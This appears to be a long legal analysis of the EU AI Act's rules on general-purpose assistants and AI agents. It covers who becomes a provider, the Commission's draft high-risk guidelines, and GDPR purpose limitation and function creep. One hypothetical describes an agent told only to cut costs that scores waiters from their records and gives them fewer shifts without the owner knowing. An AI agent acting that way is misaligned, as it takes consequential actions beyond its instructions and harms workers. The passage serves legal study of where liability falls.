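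Treating the company as the provider would raise another problem, because Article 25(4) would require a written agreement with the supplier of any outside service the agent uses, most commonly a search engine. As the companion paper explains, the search company may not know that its service has become part of a high-risk system. The open-source exemption does not obviously help, because most web services are free to use but not open-source.

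### Becoming a provider by accident

One objection to the whole approach is that an employer could become a provider without noticing. Staff using the HR assistant may move from asking for summaries to comparisons to rankings over several months, without any manager approving a recruitment tool. The consequences could be serious, since the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) puts the maximum fine for breaches at €15 million or 3% of global annual turnover.

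The increase in duties is also steep. An employer that buys recruitment software already assessed by its provider has the lighter duties of a deployer, but one whose staff turn a general assistant into recruitment software goes from very few duties to all of a provider's. According to Schnurr, the Act also does not appear to require anyone who changes a system's purpose to tell the original provider. The employer may not know it has become a provider, and the original provider may not know it now owes help.

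One reply is that the employer is still better placed than anyone else to notice the change of purpose. It can ask its recruiters how they use the assistant, forbid some uses or block the upload of CVs. The amended Article 4 also requires deployers to support their staff's understanding of AI, taking into account the context in which they use it, although deployers need not guarantee any particular level of understanding. An employer that took this duty seriously would probably discover that HR was using the assistant to compare candidates.

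Another reply is to set the threshold higher, so that an employer becomes a provider only when it decides as an organisation to use the assistant for recruitment. Schnurr warns that a low threshold could turn many deployers into providers, contrary to the Act's aim of proportionate regulation. But under a high threshold, if a recruiter informally uses a chatbot to compare candidates, those rejected would have none of the protection of the high-risk rules, even though they may be no better off than candidates rejected by official software. Whether that gap in protection is acceptable depends partly on how often staff use chatbots this way.

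### Documenting someone else's model

Even an employer that knows it has become a provider may be unable to meet a provider's duties. Boine and Rolnick's point about understaffed schools and courts applies at least as well to a restaurant, which cannot describe how another company trained a language model or check the training data for bias.

The 2026 amendment addresses part of this. The new provider now has a list of what it is owed, including documentation and known failure modes. Small and medium-sized companies may supply technical documentation in a simplified form, which the Commission must draw up, and may scale their quality management to their size. The AI Office, the Commission's unit for enforcing the Act, may also recommend voluntary model contract terms for agreements with suppliers. These terms would help a small firm with no lawyers of its own and little power to negotiate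 with a large AI company.

The exception in Article 25(2) removes much of this help for the people who most need it. A chat provider that forbids high-risk use owes no cooperation under that paragraph to a restaurant that goes ahead anyway. This is somewhat fair, since the restaurant ignored the instructions. But the provider has every reason to include such a ban, because it is easy to add and removes a burden, and if most providers do so, the duty to cooperate will seldom apply. A provider that does want to help may have little to hand over, because it had no duty to write high-risk documentation for a product in a lower tier.

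Supporters of moving the duty can accept all this and still defend the result. If a restaurant cannot show that its assistant ranks applicants fairly, perhaps it should not use the assistant for that. It could buy recruitment software from a company that has done the assessment, or have its staff read the thirty CVs. On this view, the burden is useful because it steers high-risk work towards products made for it.

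This reply is persuasive for hiring waiters, where the alternatives are cheap. It is weaker in fields where a general system could do a lot of good and few specialised products exist. The companion paper warns that suppliers may refuse to sell to makers of high-risk systems if the suppliers' own duties look uncertain or excessive, and that the loss could be large in areas such as medical treatment. The rule also steers only those employers who know about it and follow it.

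### When the agent chooses the step

The objection about agents is harder to answer, because Article 25(1)(c) moves the duty to a person who modifies the intended purpose, and there may be no such person.

An owner who asks an agent to have two waiters in place by Friday has chosen a recruitment goal, whatever steps it involves, and has given the agent access to the inbox. A court could reasonably find that the owner had put the agent to a recruitment purpose, even if the owner never mentioned ranking candidates.

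The duty is harder to assign when the agent is given a broader goal. Suppose the owner tells the agent to keep the restaurant's costs down, and it scores the current waiters and offers fewer shifts to those with the lowest scores. Managing workers is also on the Annex III list, but the owner asked only for savings. The law could treat everything an agent does as the choice of the organisation that runs it, much as employers often answer for what their employees do. Someone would then always hold the duty. But the reason for moving the duty to the owner was that the owner knew the context, and here the owner may not know that the agent has scored anyone.

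According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 extend to agentic systems that coordinate linked actions where those actions serve a high-risk purpose. This helps to decide which risk tier an agent belongs in, but a high-risk system also needs a provider, and Article 25 determines whether that is the agent's maker or its user.

Schnurr asks the Commission to settle that choice in guidance, along with the threshold for everyday use by staff and the duties to notify and cooperate. In December 2025 the Commission promised guidelines on value-chain responsibilities during 2026 (MLex, *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says*, 2025). Its list of planned documents, reproduced in EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, includes separate guidelines on substantial modification. The Commission has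 since released a draft of another item on the list, a template for assessing the impact of high-risk systems on fundamental rights, but by early December 2026 it had apparently not published even a draft of the value-chain guidelines. It has about a year left before Article 25 and the other high-risk duties begin to apply to Annex III systems.

### Private users

A parent who asks a chat assistant to rank ten applicants to be the family's nanny does much the same thing as the restaurant owner, and the applicant ranked last loses the job in the same way. But the parent is a private user and therefore not a deployer under the Act. Article 25(1) also covers any "other third-party", and a lawyer might argue that this includes the parent, but it would be strange to exempt private users from a deployer's duties and then give them the heavier duties of a provider.

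The gap is probably small for most of Annex III. Banks set credit scores, police forces assess suspects and schools grade exams, and none of them can claim to be acting privately. Household hiring is one of the few listed activities that ordinary people carry out at home. Moving the duty does not help there, because the law has nobody to move it to. Either the nanny goes without the protection of the high-risk rules, or the assistant's original provider has to comply with them.

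## The case for holding providers to every use they do not exclude

The applicant for the nanny's job would have some protection if the assistant's provider had to meet the high-risk requirements before selling it to anyone. On 19 May 2026 the European Commission proposed a rule with roughly that effect. Under its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a company that sells a general assistant without ruling out high-risk uses counts as having intended those uses.

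The French presidency's "possible use" rule of 2022 had a similar aim, but France wanted to write it into the Act. The Commission is instead interpreting the definition of intended purpose that lawmakers eventually adopted, and its guidelines are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the Commission acknowledges in the draft. Still, the national authorities that check companies' classifications will probably give the guidelines a lot of weight.

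The draft came out more than three months late, according to the law firm DLA Piper's commentary *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026). The consultation on it closed on 23 July. A shorter DLA Piper note, *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, gave the end of 2026 as the expected date for the final version. The Commission had apparently not adopted one by early December.

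### Paragraphs 10 to 14

The rule is in paragraph 12 and builds on the two paragraphs before it. Paragraph 10 repeats the Act's definition of intended purpose and distinguishes it from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Under paragraph 11, providers should unambiguously describe the uses they envisage, and the various contexts if there are several.

Paragraph 12 applies if a provider's materials describe a system as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions" without consistently restricting what it is for or ruling out high-risk uses. The Commission will treat the system's intended purpose as including high-risk uses, "in particular" where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. The materials include contracts, terms of service and usage policies, which the Act's definition of intended purpose does not mention. A disclaimer in the terms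 of service is not enough if the provider's examples or product positioning promote the use it disclaims. Limits must be "clearly, concretely, and coherently described across all materials".

Paragraph 13 leaves the assessment to the provider, supervised by national authorities. Paragraph 14 notes that others can become providers under Article 25.

The Act did not settle what purpose, if any, a chat assistant has. The Commission has now chosen one very broad purpose, which it interprets as including every use on the high-risk list. In *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default*, Smith (2026) notes that this changes what some people had assumed about general-purpose assistants.

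The choice also determines how to treat an employer who ranks job applicants with an assistant meant for "helping users". On the Commission's reading, ranking applicants is part of the assistant's intended purpose, so the assistant is high-risk. Ranking counts as misuse only if the provider has properly excluded it. The law firm Wilson Sonsini likewise reads the draft to mean that foreseeable misuse is not by itself part of the intended purpose.

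### Applying the test to three assistants

A provider can apply paragraph 12 by asking four questions in order:

1. Do the advertisements, examples or other materials promote a use listed in Annex III? If so, the intended purpose includes that use, whatever the terms of service say.
2. If not, do the materials present the system as suitable for a wide range of contexts and functions? If they describe only specific uses, only those uses count.
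3. If the materials are broad, do they all exclude high-risk uses clearly and concretely? If so, the system stays out of the high-risk tier.
4. If they do not, are high-risk uses feasible and foreseeable given what the system can do? If so, the system is high-risk. If not, the answer is uncertain, because the Commission wrote "in particular" and not "only".

A provider whose system is classified as high-risk can still seek an exemption under Article 6(3), but a general assistant will rarely qualify because its provider intends it for much more than narrow or preparatory tasks.

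Suppose three companies sell chat assistants called AnyTask, OfficePal and Scribe. All three products contain the same language model and can do the same things.

AnyTask's slogan is "for any task". Its maker has neither mentioned hiring in an advertisement nor excluded it. Comparing CVs is plainly feasible and foreseeable, so AnyTask is high-risk even if no customer ever gives it a CV. The European Commission explains in the part of the draft on Annex III that a system need not be in use to be high-risk, because the provider must assess the intended use before release.

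OfficePal's terms of service forbid customers to use it for employment decisions and require that a person always make the final choice. But its advertisement shows an HR manager picking from a ranked shortlist, so OfficePal fails at the first question. Requiring a person to make the final choice does not alter this result, because the Commission considers that human involvement cannot change the purpose for which a provider intends a system. Products like OfficePal may be common, as DLA Piper observes that many providers of general-purpose AI market it for areas such as recruitment, legal research and public-sector decision-making.

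Scribe's maker sells it for writing, planning and research. The website, manual and contract all exclude certain uses, including ranking job applicants, scoring credit and marking exams, and no advertisement shows it doing any of them. Scribe is not high-risk, even though it would rank thirty applicants for a waiter's job exactly as well as AnyTask. If a restaurant owner used it to rank applicants anyway, Article 25 would determine whether the owner had become the provider.

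The draft leaves some doubt about how detailed Scribe's list must be. A sentence excluding "any use listed in Annex III" would be complete, but few restaurant owners know what Annex III contains, and the word "concretely" suggests that the provider should name the uses. BSA's *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), the software association's reply to the Commission, asks for examples of sufficient contractual limits, which paragraph 12 does not give.

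The draft also doesn't address what happens when customers ignore the exclusion. Paragraph 12 omits the French text's good-faith condition and its duty to act against widespread misuse. Scribe's maker could learn that half its business customers were ranking CVs and still stay outside the high-risk tier, as long as its materials stayed consistent. An authority might argue that a company that quietly depends on those customers has "positioned" its product for hiring, but that would stretch the word's meaning.

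### Linked systems and agents

A company might try to avoid the high-risk tier by splitting its recruitment software into modules. One extracts details from CVs, another compares those details with the job description, and a third books the interviews. The extraction and booking modules would probably be exempt if a regulator judged each module separately.

Paragraph 75 rules this out. When several AI systems form a larger one and their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual, the Commission treats them as a single system. If the combined system is intended for a use in Annex III, all of it is high-risk and the modules lose their separate exemptions. The same rule applies to agentic systems that "coordinate and interact through linked actions", provided that together they serve "an intended high-risk purpose".

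Paragraph 76 makes an exception for separable parts. A strictly procedural function can keep its exemption if it does not structure or feed outputs that materially influence the examination of an individual case. A calendar tool that receives the names of candidates a manager has already chosen should qualify. A tool that extracts CV data for a ranking module probably would not. The law firm Freshfields describes this as a limited carve-out.

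The restaurant's agent, told to have two waiters in place by Friday, reads the applications, extracts the details, compares the candidates and books the interviews. Under paragraph 75, these steps count as one system only if they serve an intended high-risk purpose, and perhaps nobody consciously formed one. But under paragraph 12, if the agent's maker sold it for every kind of task and excluded nothing, its intended purpose already includes recruitment, which can meet that condition.

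The two paragraphs would therefore fill much, but not all, of the gap that Schnurr found in Article 25 for agents whose high-risk use nobody chose. If the maker had consistently excluded employment uses and the owner had asked the agent only to keep costs down, the agent could still score the current waiters without anyone having intended a high-risk use.

Horion, a lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons, called the single-system rule "a particularly helpful signal" for agentic AI. However, the Commission states the rule twice, and the version in paragraph 90 omits the condition that the linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. It withdraws the Article 6(3) exemption from a system that belongs to "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems".

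An agent might file CVs by vacancy and book interviews with the candidates a manager has picked, without evaluating anyone. Under paragraphs 75 and 76, both functions should keep their exemptions, but on a literal reading of paragraph 90 they lose them because they are part of an agent. Since most agents consist of interconnected parts, that reading would come close to abolishing the exemption for agents. The wording of paragraph 90 may be a drafting slip. It refers readers to paragraph 72 for an explanation, but that paragraph is about the meaning of "natural persons". The Commission presumably meant paragraph 75, whose narrower wording is easier to defend.

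BSA's complaint that component makers would be held responsible for their customers' decisions is also strongest against paragraph 90, because that paragraph classifies the component itself. Paragraph 75 classifies the combined system, so its assembler alone could be held responsible. The worry about circumvention justifies treating modules as one system when a single company has split them up to escape the rules, but it is a poor reason to burden an independent firm whose CV extractor ended up in someone else's ranking software. BSA adds that "material influence" has no reliable boundary and could cover an entire business process.

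### Why hold the provider responsible?

The argument for paragraph 12 begins with the money a company earns by advertising an assistant for any task. Customers can buy one subscription instead of a dozen specialised products, and some will subscribe partly because the assistant can help with hiring. It seems unfair for the provider to collect that revenue while a restaurant that hires with the assistant, and has no engineers, takes on all the legal duties.

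The provider's greater control is also a reason to hold it responsible. It designs the product and writes the advertising, and can remove recruitment from both, whereas the restaurant can only stop using the assistant for CVs.

Dantas defends the paragraph most directly in *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*. Dantas represents a Portuguese technology cooperative on the AI Act Advisory Forum, which advises the Commission and has roughly 180 members, including OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. Dantas writes that OpenAI evidently knows how to block a capability, since ChatGPT already refuses to explain how to make a bomb, even though large providers imply that they cannot constrain their models.

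The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a provider can recognise a request for bomb-making instructions from its content, while a request to compare two CVs may not reveal who is asking. But paragraph 12 does not depend on the comparison, because it calls for coherent limits in the provider's materials and does not mention a technical block.

Dantas also wants regulators to apply the high-risk rules alongside the separate rules for the most capable models, because the first set concerns what people use a system for and the second concerns how powerful the model is. Holding a provider to the broad purpose it advertises would then not replace the rules on capability.

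The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe (CDT Europe), a digital rights organisation, supports part of the Commission's approach. According to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance*, it wants any system that materially influences decisions to stay high-risk, even if the system appears to meet one of the conditions for an exemption. The rule on modules follows much the same reasoning. CDT Europe also criticises examples in the draft that suggest human oversight can take a system out of the high-risk tier. It warns of automation bias, people's tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output even when they formally make the decision. For example, a recruiter given a ranked list of thirty CVs may read only the top five.

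By contrast, BSA asks the Commission in its consultation reply to exempt tools that sort applicants by whether they have the experience a recruiter has specified, if a recruiter then reviews the result. Under the Commission's draft, a tool does not qualify for the exemption for narrow procedural tasks if it scores or ranks data, or labels it "useful" or "less useful" for the human assessment.

CDT Europe does not clearly support paragraph 12 on general-purpose AI. It notes that general-purpose models may become high-risk when someone deploys them, even if the original provider did not intend that, and it asks the Commission to specify when a deployer takes on a provider's responsibilities. That request is at least as consistent with moving the duty to deployers as with keeping it with the provider.

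### A purpose test or a capability test?

BSA argues that paragraph 12 "converts the Act's intended-purpose test into a capability test". A general-purpose system can serve many purposes, and no provider can technically prevent every foreseeable high-risk use. If a system is high-risk unless its provider prevents all such uses, every general-purpose system is high-risk. BSA concludes in its consultation reply that the draft would "effectively eliminate" general-purpose systems as a category.

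Dantas calls this a straw man. Under paragraph 12, ability alone does not make a system high-risk. The provider must also have presented the system as good for everything and failed to limit it properly.

The text supports Dantas. AnyTask and Scribe have identical abilities but fall into different tiers, which could not happen under a capability test. BSA's argument depends on reading "exclude" as "prevent". But the European Commission looks at what the provider's materials describe, and a company can exclude a use in its manual without being able to stop it. In the Annex III part of the draft, the Commission also writes that intended purpose is "the only relevant determinant" of whether a system is high-risk under Article 6(2), and that a system whose purpose does not include a listed use cannot be high-risk by that route.

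DLA Piper reads the draft's treatment of HR tools as a move away from stated purpose and towards a test based on a tool's real effect on individuals. This fairly describes how the Commission discusses influence on decisions. But even for the exemptions, the provider must consider which tasks it intends the system to perform, so stated purpose remains the starting point.

BSA has a point about one sentence in paragraph 12. Where a provider has advertised a system broadly and excluded no uses, the Commission looks at whether high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable given the system's capabilities. Nearly every current chat assistant can rank job applicants, so the answer will nearly always be yes. For these providers, paragraph 12 works much like a capability test. But they can avoid it by excluding high-risk uses, which would make no difference if capability were the real criterion.

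Oddly, though, BSA asks the Commission to remedy this by deleting the sentence about feasible and foreseeable uses. The presumption is in the sentence before, so the deletion would leave it in place and remove the paragraph's only hint that a system incapable of high-risk work might avoid the high-risk classification.

A better legal objection relies on the Act's definition of intended purpose as the use "specified" in the provider's information, including "the specific context and conditions of use". The slogan "for any task" specifies no context. A court might hold that a provider does not specify hiring as a use by failing to mention it, and that the Commission is using guidelines to revive a rule on possible use that lawmakers left out of the Act in 2024. Article 25(1)(c) gives this view some support because it refers to general-purpose systems that are not high-risk until someone changes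 their purpose, so lawmakers evidently expected such systems to exist.

They would still exist under paragraph 12, since Scribe is one of them. The ordinary meaning of "any task" includes ranking job applicants, so a seller who promises that a product can do any task has not excluded hiring. The Commission's interpretation is therefore defensible, but a company with enough at stake could reasonably challenge it in court.

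BSA's consultation reply also proposes that a general-purpose system should stay out of the high-risk tier if its provider clearly presents it as not specifically designed for high-risk uses, even if the provider does not exclude those uses. Such a statement would probably not satisfy paragraph 12 as drafted. "Not designed for hiring" still lets customers use the assistant for hiring, and a provider could write it on every product without losing sales.

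In *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), ACT, a trade association for small technology businesses, asks the Commission to confirm that a narrow product does not become high-risk just because the general model inside it can do more. The draft already seems to give that result, since a provider who describes only specific uses does not trigger the presumption. ACT also asks for practical guidance on how to document such limits on use, which a firm without lawyers would need.

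### What a provider would do

Dantas lists three honest choices for a provider: meet the requirements for the high-risk uses alone, meet them for the whole system, or offer a version that actually prevents those uses. The wording of paragraph 12 also allows the cheaper choice of excluding the uses in every document without changing the product.

Full compliance would be very hard for AnyTask because its presumed purposes cover all of Annex III, including hiring, credit, exams and policing, and each purpose needs its own evidence about data and accuracy. Boine and Rolnick's objection about data applies fully here. A company that wants to sell to the recruitment market would do better to offer a separate hiring edition, put it through the conformity assessment, and exclude hiring from the general edition.

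Paragraph 12 does not require providers to block high-risk requests in the product. Blocking them costs less than full compliance but annoys customers, including applicants who only want to compare two CVs. A provider might still do it to show an authority that its exclusions are sincere, or because it fears what journalists would find.

Most providers would therefore start by revising how they describe their products. Wilson Sonsini already advises companies to draft their promotional materials, contracts and instructions carefully, and to avoid language that promotes high-risk uses unless they intend to sell a high-risk system. OfficePal's maker would have to give up its best advertisement, but companies could no longer sell help with hiring on one page and forbid it on another.

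The job applicants might gain very little from this. Once its maker removes the advertisement and makes the exclusion consistent, OfficePal leaves the high-risk tier but keeps all its abilities, and some employers will keep using it to rank CVs. Those employers may become providers under Article 25, but an exclusion clear enough for paragraph 12 would probably release OfficePal's maker from the duty to help them under Article 25(2).

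## The case for binding systems to a purpose: function creep in data protection law

The AI Act uses a product's stated purpose mainly to classify its risk, so OfficePal's maker could leave the high-risk tier by rewriting its documents. In data protection law, a stated purpose also limits later use. An organisation that collects personal data for one purpose may not use it for an incompatible one unless the person consents or a law allows it.

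Lawyers call this rule purpose limitation. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024), in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, find a version of it in American privacy principles from 1973. They want lawmakers to bind AI models to a purpose in a similar way. Whether that would work depends partly on how well the existing rule has stopped data from being used for other purposes.

### Specified, explicit and legitimate purposes

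Article 5(1)(b) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since May 2018, requires controllers to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes". A controller is whoever decides why and how to process the data, and it must settle these purposes by the time it collects the data. According to Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's *KI-Regulierung durch Zweckbindung für Modelle* (2024), a German-language companion paper, a legitimate purpose must comply with the law as a whole, not just data protection law. A restaurant that openly collected CVs to weed out pregnant applicants would have a specified and explicit purpose, but not a legitimate one.

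The fullest official account of the rule is Opinion 03/2013, written in April 2013 by the Article 29 Working Party, which then brought together the EU's data protection authorities. It covers the 1995 directive that the GDPR later replaced. The press release describes the rule as a balance between predictability for the people concerned and flexibility for organisations, which may find a use for data that nobody had specified (Article 29 Working Party, 2013).

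Hunton's *Purpose limitation clarity at last*, a law firm's commentary, divides the rule into purpose specification and compatible use. The Opinion was strict about specification. According to the summary in WSGR Data Advisor's *European Regulators Opine on Purpose Limitation Principle* (2013), it advised avoiding generic descriptions such as "marketing" or "IT-security" and breaking general purposes into sub-purposes. "Helping users" would be far too vague by that standard.

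The rule is looser for later uses, which need only be compatible with the original purpose rather than match it. The GDPR treats archiving in the public interest, scientific or historical research and statistics as compatible, subject to safeguards. For other new uses that rest on neither consent nor a suitable law, the controller must apply the compatibility test in Article 6(4).

### The compatibility test in the Digi case

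After a technical fault on a server in 2018, Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider, copied part of its customer database into a new one to run tests and correct errors. It failed to delete the copy, and an ethical hacker accessed it in September 2019. Digi reported the breach, and in May 2020 the Hungarian data protection authority fined it 100 million forints (about €280,000), according to GALA's *To Copy, or Not To Copy, That Is the Question*.

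Digi challenged the fine, and a Budapest court asked the EU's highest court whether the copying had breached purpose limitation. The answer came on 20 October 2022 in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság*. Article 6(4) lists five factors, and the case shows how each of them works:

- The link between the old purpose and the new one. Digi had collected the data to conclude and perform subscription contracts. Errors in the customer database could disrupt the service that those contracts promised, so the link was close.
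- The context of collection, especially the relationship between the controller and the people concerned. Subscribers can reasonably expect their provider to keep its customer records in working order.
- The nature of the data. Health data or criminal records would weigh against reuse, but nothing before the Court suggested that Digi's test data was sensitive.
- The consequences for the people concerned. Testing a database does not in itself change anyone's contract or bill.
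- Safeguards, such as encryption or replacing names with codes. The Court saw no sign that these were missing but left the point for the Hungarian court to check.

The Court held that purpose limitation does not prevent a company from making such a copy, provided that the new use is compatible with the original purpose. It left the Budapest court to decide whether Digi's use was compatible. Even if making the copy was lawful, a separate rule, storage limitation, barred Digi from keeping it for longer than the tests and corrections required.

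Bird & Bird's *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action* treats the five factors as examples and suggests that meeting even one may be enough. This seems too generous because, although the list is open-ended, Article 6(4) requires the controller to take all five into account. If Digi had used the same records to guess which subscribers were in financial trouble and sold their names to lenders, encrypting the file would hardly have made this use compatible with supplying broadband.

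Controllers apply the test to themselves, much as AI providers classify their own systems. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier call the criteria rather insubstantial and arbitrary, and complain that controllers can avoid the test by obtaining consent, which people often give without a real choice. Digi's case began with a hacker's breach, and without it the authority might never have learned of the test database.

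### What makes a new use function creep

Critics of a new use often call it function creep. The legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops found that hundreds of publications a year used the term but none had analysed the concept. In a passage reproduced by The Living Library, he writes that "creep" can suggest slowness, invisibility, stealth or uncanniness, and that the literature is unclear about what is wrong with function creep.

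*The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines function creep as a change in a data-processing system's "proper activity" that transforms the system without anyone quite noticing and is therefore open to dispute. A restaurant that adds online payment to its booking system has expanded the system, but customers can see the change and it is still a booking system. Suppose instead that the restaurant records what regular guests drink so that it can order wine, then uses the records to send them offers, and finally sells a list of heavy drinkers to an insurer. Each step looks like a modest extension of the last, but the booking system has become a source of health predictions.

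Function creep differs from ordinary innovation in that a change in kind looks like a continuation of the existing use, so it does not get the debate it deserves. Calling a new use creep is a demand for that debate, and Koops's definition leaves open whether the use is wrong.

An essay from the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, replies that Koops and others treat function creep as an exception when it is how algorithmic systems normally operate. Taking on new functions is a core feature of these systems, the essay argues, so people should expect repurposing to infringe rights at times. This argument applies better to chat assistants than to booking systems. Koops's definition requires a "proper activity" from which a system can depart, and that activity is as hard to name as an intended purpose when an assistant is sold for any task.

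### Eurodac, TraceTogether and Luca

Eurodac, the EU's database of asylum seekers' fingerprints, opened in January 2003 so that governments could work out which country was responsible for an asylum claim. Police forces wanted access, and in 2013 the EU adopted a regulation that let them and Europol, the EU's police agency, search Eurodac from July 2015. Searches had to concern terrorism or another serious crime, and the police had to try other databases first. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, had objected that the data's existence did not justify using it for another purpose. In 2024 the EU adopted a further regulation that added facial images and lowered the minimum age for fingerprinting from fourteen to six.

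Purpose limitation delayed police access to Eurodac by about twelve years and probably helped shape the conditions for it, but a new law eventually allowed that access. Article 6(4) of the GDPR now expressly allows EU or national law to authorise an incompatible use if that is necessary and proportionate for certain public aims. The courts apply the same provision to smaller changes of purpose. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, Judgment of 2 March 2023, C-268/21, Norra Stockholm Bygg* describes a Swedish civil case about an electronic staff register compiled for tax checks. The Court of Justice held that an order to produce the register in the civil proceedings had to be necessary and proportionate.

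Function creep happened faster in Singapore. In March 2020 the government launched TraceTogether, an app that recorded which phones had been near each other, and assured the public that it would use the data only to trace Covid-19 contacts. In January 2021 a minister told parliament that the police could obtain the data under the ordinary code of criminal procedure. It then emerged that they had already sought it in a murder investigation. After a public outcry, parliament passed a law in February 2021 that restricted police use to seven categories of serious crime.

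No purpose rule prevented function creep in Singapore, because the country's data protection statute does not bind public agencies and the original assurance had no legal force. The new law narrowed police access to the data but allowed it for as long as the data existed. People who had installed the app because of the original assurance were left with a weaker one.

Germany had a stricter rule for Luca, an app people used to check in at restaurants and events during the pandemic. The infection protection law allowed such data to be used only for contact tracing. In November 2021 a man died after falling as he left a restaurant in Mainz. To find witnesses, the police had the local health office obtain the check-in data, and contacted 21 guests. When journalists reported this in January 2022, the public prosecutor's office conceded that there had been no legal basis for using the data, apologised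 and promised not to use it any further.

In Mainz, the rule did not prevent the first misuse, but it stopped the misuse from continuing, and no later law legalised it. The German ban left little room for argument because it named one purpose and excluded all others. A compatibility test would have let the police argue that finding witnesses to a death was close enough to the original purpose. However, the ban became effective only because the press reported the misuse.

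### What carries over to AI systems

These cases all concern data that somebody collected for a known reason. The GDPR requires controllers to tell people the purpose and, in most organisations, to keep a record of it. An authority can compare that record with what the controller later did. A language model's ability to rank job applicants has no original purpose to record, and it has no controller in the legal sense, although many companies may control systems that use it.

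The difference produces an odd result for the restaurant owner, because ranking the CVs could make the assistant high-risk under the AI Act without changing the purpose for which the CVs are used. Thirty people sent them in so that the owner could choose a waiter, and the ranking serves that purpose. Purpose limitation is therefore little obstacle to it, though other parts of the GDPR may restrict it, especially if no person takes the final decision.

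Suppose instead that the agent the owner told to keep costs down scores waiters using their clocking-in times, which the restaurant recorded to pay wages, and the messages in which they called in sick. It then gives fewer shifts to those with the lowest scores. It is doubtful whether anyone has modified the agent's purpose under the AI Act. Under the GDPR, however, the owner is still the controller, and the times and messages each had an original purpose. Scoring staff would do badly on several of the five factors, because the messages contain health information and the waiters lose income.

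Because purpose limitation follows the data, it can reach some of the steps that agents choose for themselves. It can also reach sensitive uses that an assistant's makers never planned for. When a child protection worker in the Australian state of Victoria entered case details into ChatGPT, the privacy regulator could pursue the worker's department regardless of ChatGPT's intended purpose. But purpose limitation covers only personal data, and a breach may be hard to notice when an agent reads a whole inbox to complete one task. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the AI Act does not fill this gap, because it does not adequately protect personal data when agents move between people's private and professional lives. The GDPR also exempts purely personal activities, so when a parent uses AI to rank applicants for a job as the family's nanny, it protects the applicants no more than the AI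 Act does.

Training a model on data collected for another purpose is also a further use. Funta and Kohlenz point out in *Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR* that shops seldom collect purchase histories or loyalty-card data to train models, yet often want to reuse them for predictions. This reuse must pass the compatibility test or rest on consent or a law. According to ICANN's *Article 29 WP Clarifies Purpose Limitation Principles*, the 2013 Opinion described specific opt-in consent as almost always necessary for big-data processing that directly affects individuals. PANELFIT's *Purpose limitation*, from a set of guidelines on data protection in research, advises controllers to settle the purpose before training begins.

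### Purpose limitation for models

Mühlhoff, a philosopher, and Ruschemeier, a lawyer, think the existing rule leaves a gap between training and use. In their main example, a university hospital trains a model to predict psychiatric conditions from voice recordings. Patients volunteer their recordings and medical files to help improve treatment. The hospital anonymises the data, and the trained model contains nothing that identifies a patient.

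The hospital then sells the model to an insurer, which runs it on recordings from its telephone hotline. The GDPR does not cover the sale, because it applies only to personal data and the model contains none. The GDPR does cover the insurer's predictions about a particular caller, but a caller who refuses consent might not get insurance. The patients cannot object, because the predictions are about other people. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier conclude that anonymisation "breaks the purpose limitation" attached to the original data.

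The example is only partly invented. According to heise online's *AI models*, an interview with the two scholars, one company already offers employers software to recognise depressed applicants by their voices. The scholars also cite UK Biobank, a large British research database that shared anonymised datasets with insurance companies. That case shows how easily data can move from medical research to insurers, but it does not show that an insurer used the data to score anyone.

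They propose two rules to close the gap:

1. Developers may train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which someone collected its training data.
2. Anyone who trains a model on a dataset must be able to prove why it was originally collected, and the model must keep to those purposes.

The first rule would stop the insurer from using the hospital's model, and the second would stop it from buying the anonymised recordings and training its own.

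Before training or reusing a model, a developer would have to trace the purpose of the data and assess possible secondary uses, including those it did not intend. If it found high-risk uses, such as those in Annex III, it would have to register the model in a public database. It would need permission from a supervisory authority to release a registered model openly, and the authority might instead require "hosted access", where outsiders use the model through a connection the developer controls.

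This goes well beyond Article 25 of the AI Act, which would let the insurer give the hospital's model a new purpose and become the provider of a high-risk system. The proposal would bar the insurer from using the model for insurance at all, however good its documentation. The assessment resembles the French "possible use" rule of 2022, because a developer would have to consider what a model could do as well as what its manual describes.

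Part of the argument for acting so early is that misuse is hard to prove later. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier imagine a model that estimates a person's risk of hepatitis B from social media activity. An employer builds it into a larger hiring model that outputs only "invite" or "do not invite", so a rejected applicant has almost no chance of discovering that the hepatitis estimate played a part. The example supports controls on the transfer of models, but it also exposes a weakness in the proposal. An authority would have just as much trouble finding a forbidden model hidden inside a larger one, although a register would at least give it somewhere to start.

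### Could general-purpose models exist under such a rule?

One objection is that a language model has no single purpose to register. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, consulted on purpose limitation in generative AI between February and April 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Closed Consultation on purpose limitation in the generative AI lifecycle*. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank within the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, told the ICO that regulators should not apply purpose limitation to general-purpose models at all, because their potential uses are unknown "by definition". Roemmich describes the same difficulty as a paradox, in which laws that assume bounded purposes have to govern systems whose function is to go beyond them.

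Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier accept much of this. They write in the German paper that purpose limitation should also apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk, the AI Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. This, they write, would rule out models with open-ended purposes. They propose that a democratic process draw up a list of permitted purposes, actors and settings for models with systemic risk. A language model could then have many purposes, such as translation, tutoring and programming, but a legislature would have approved each of them.

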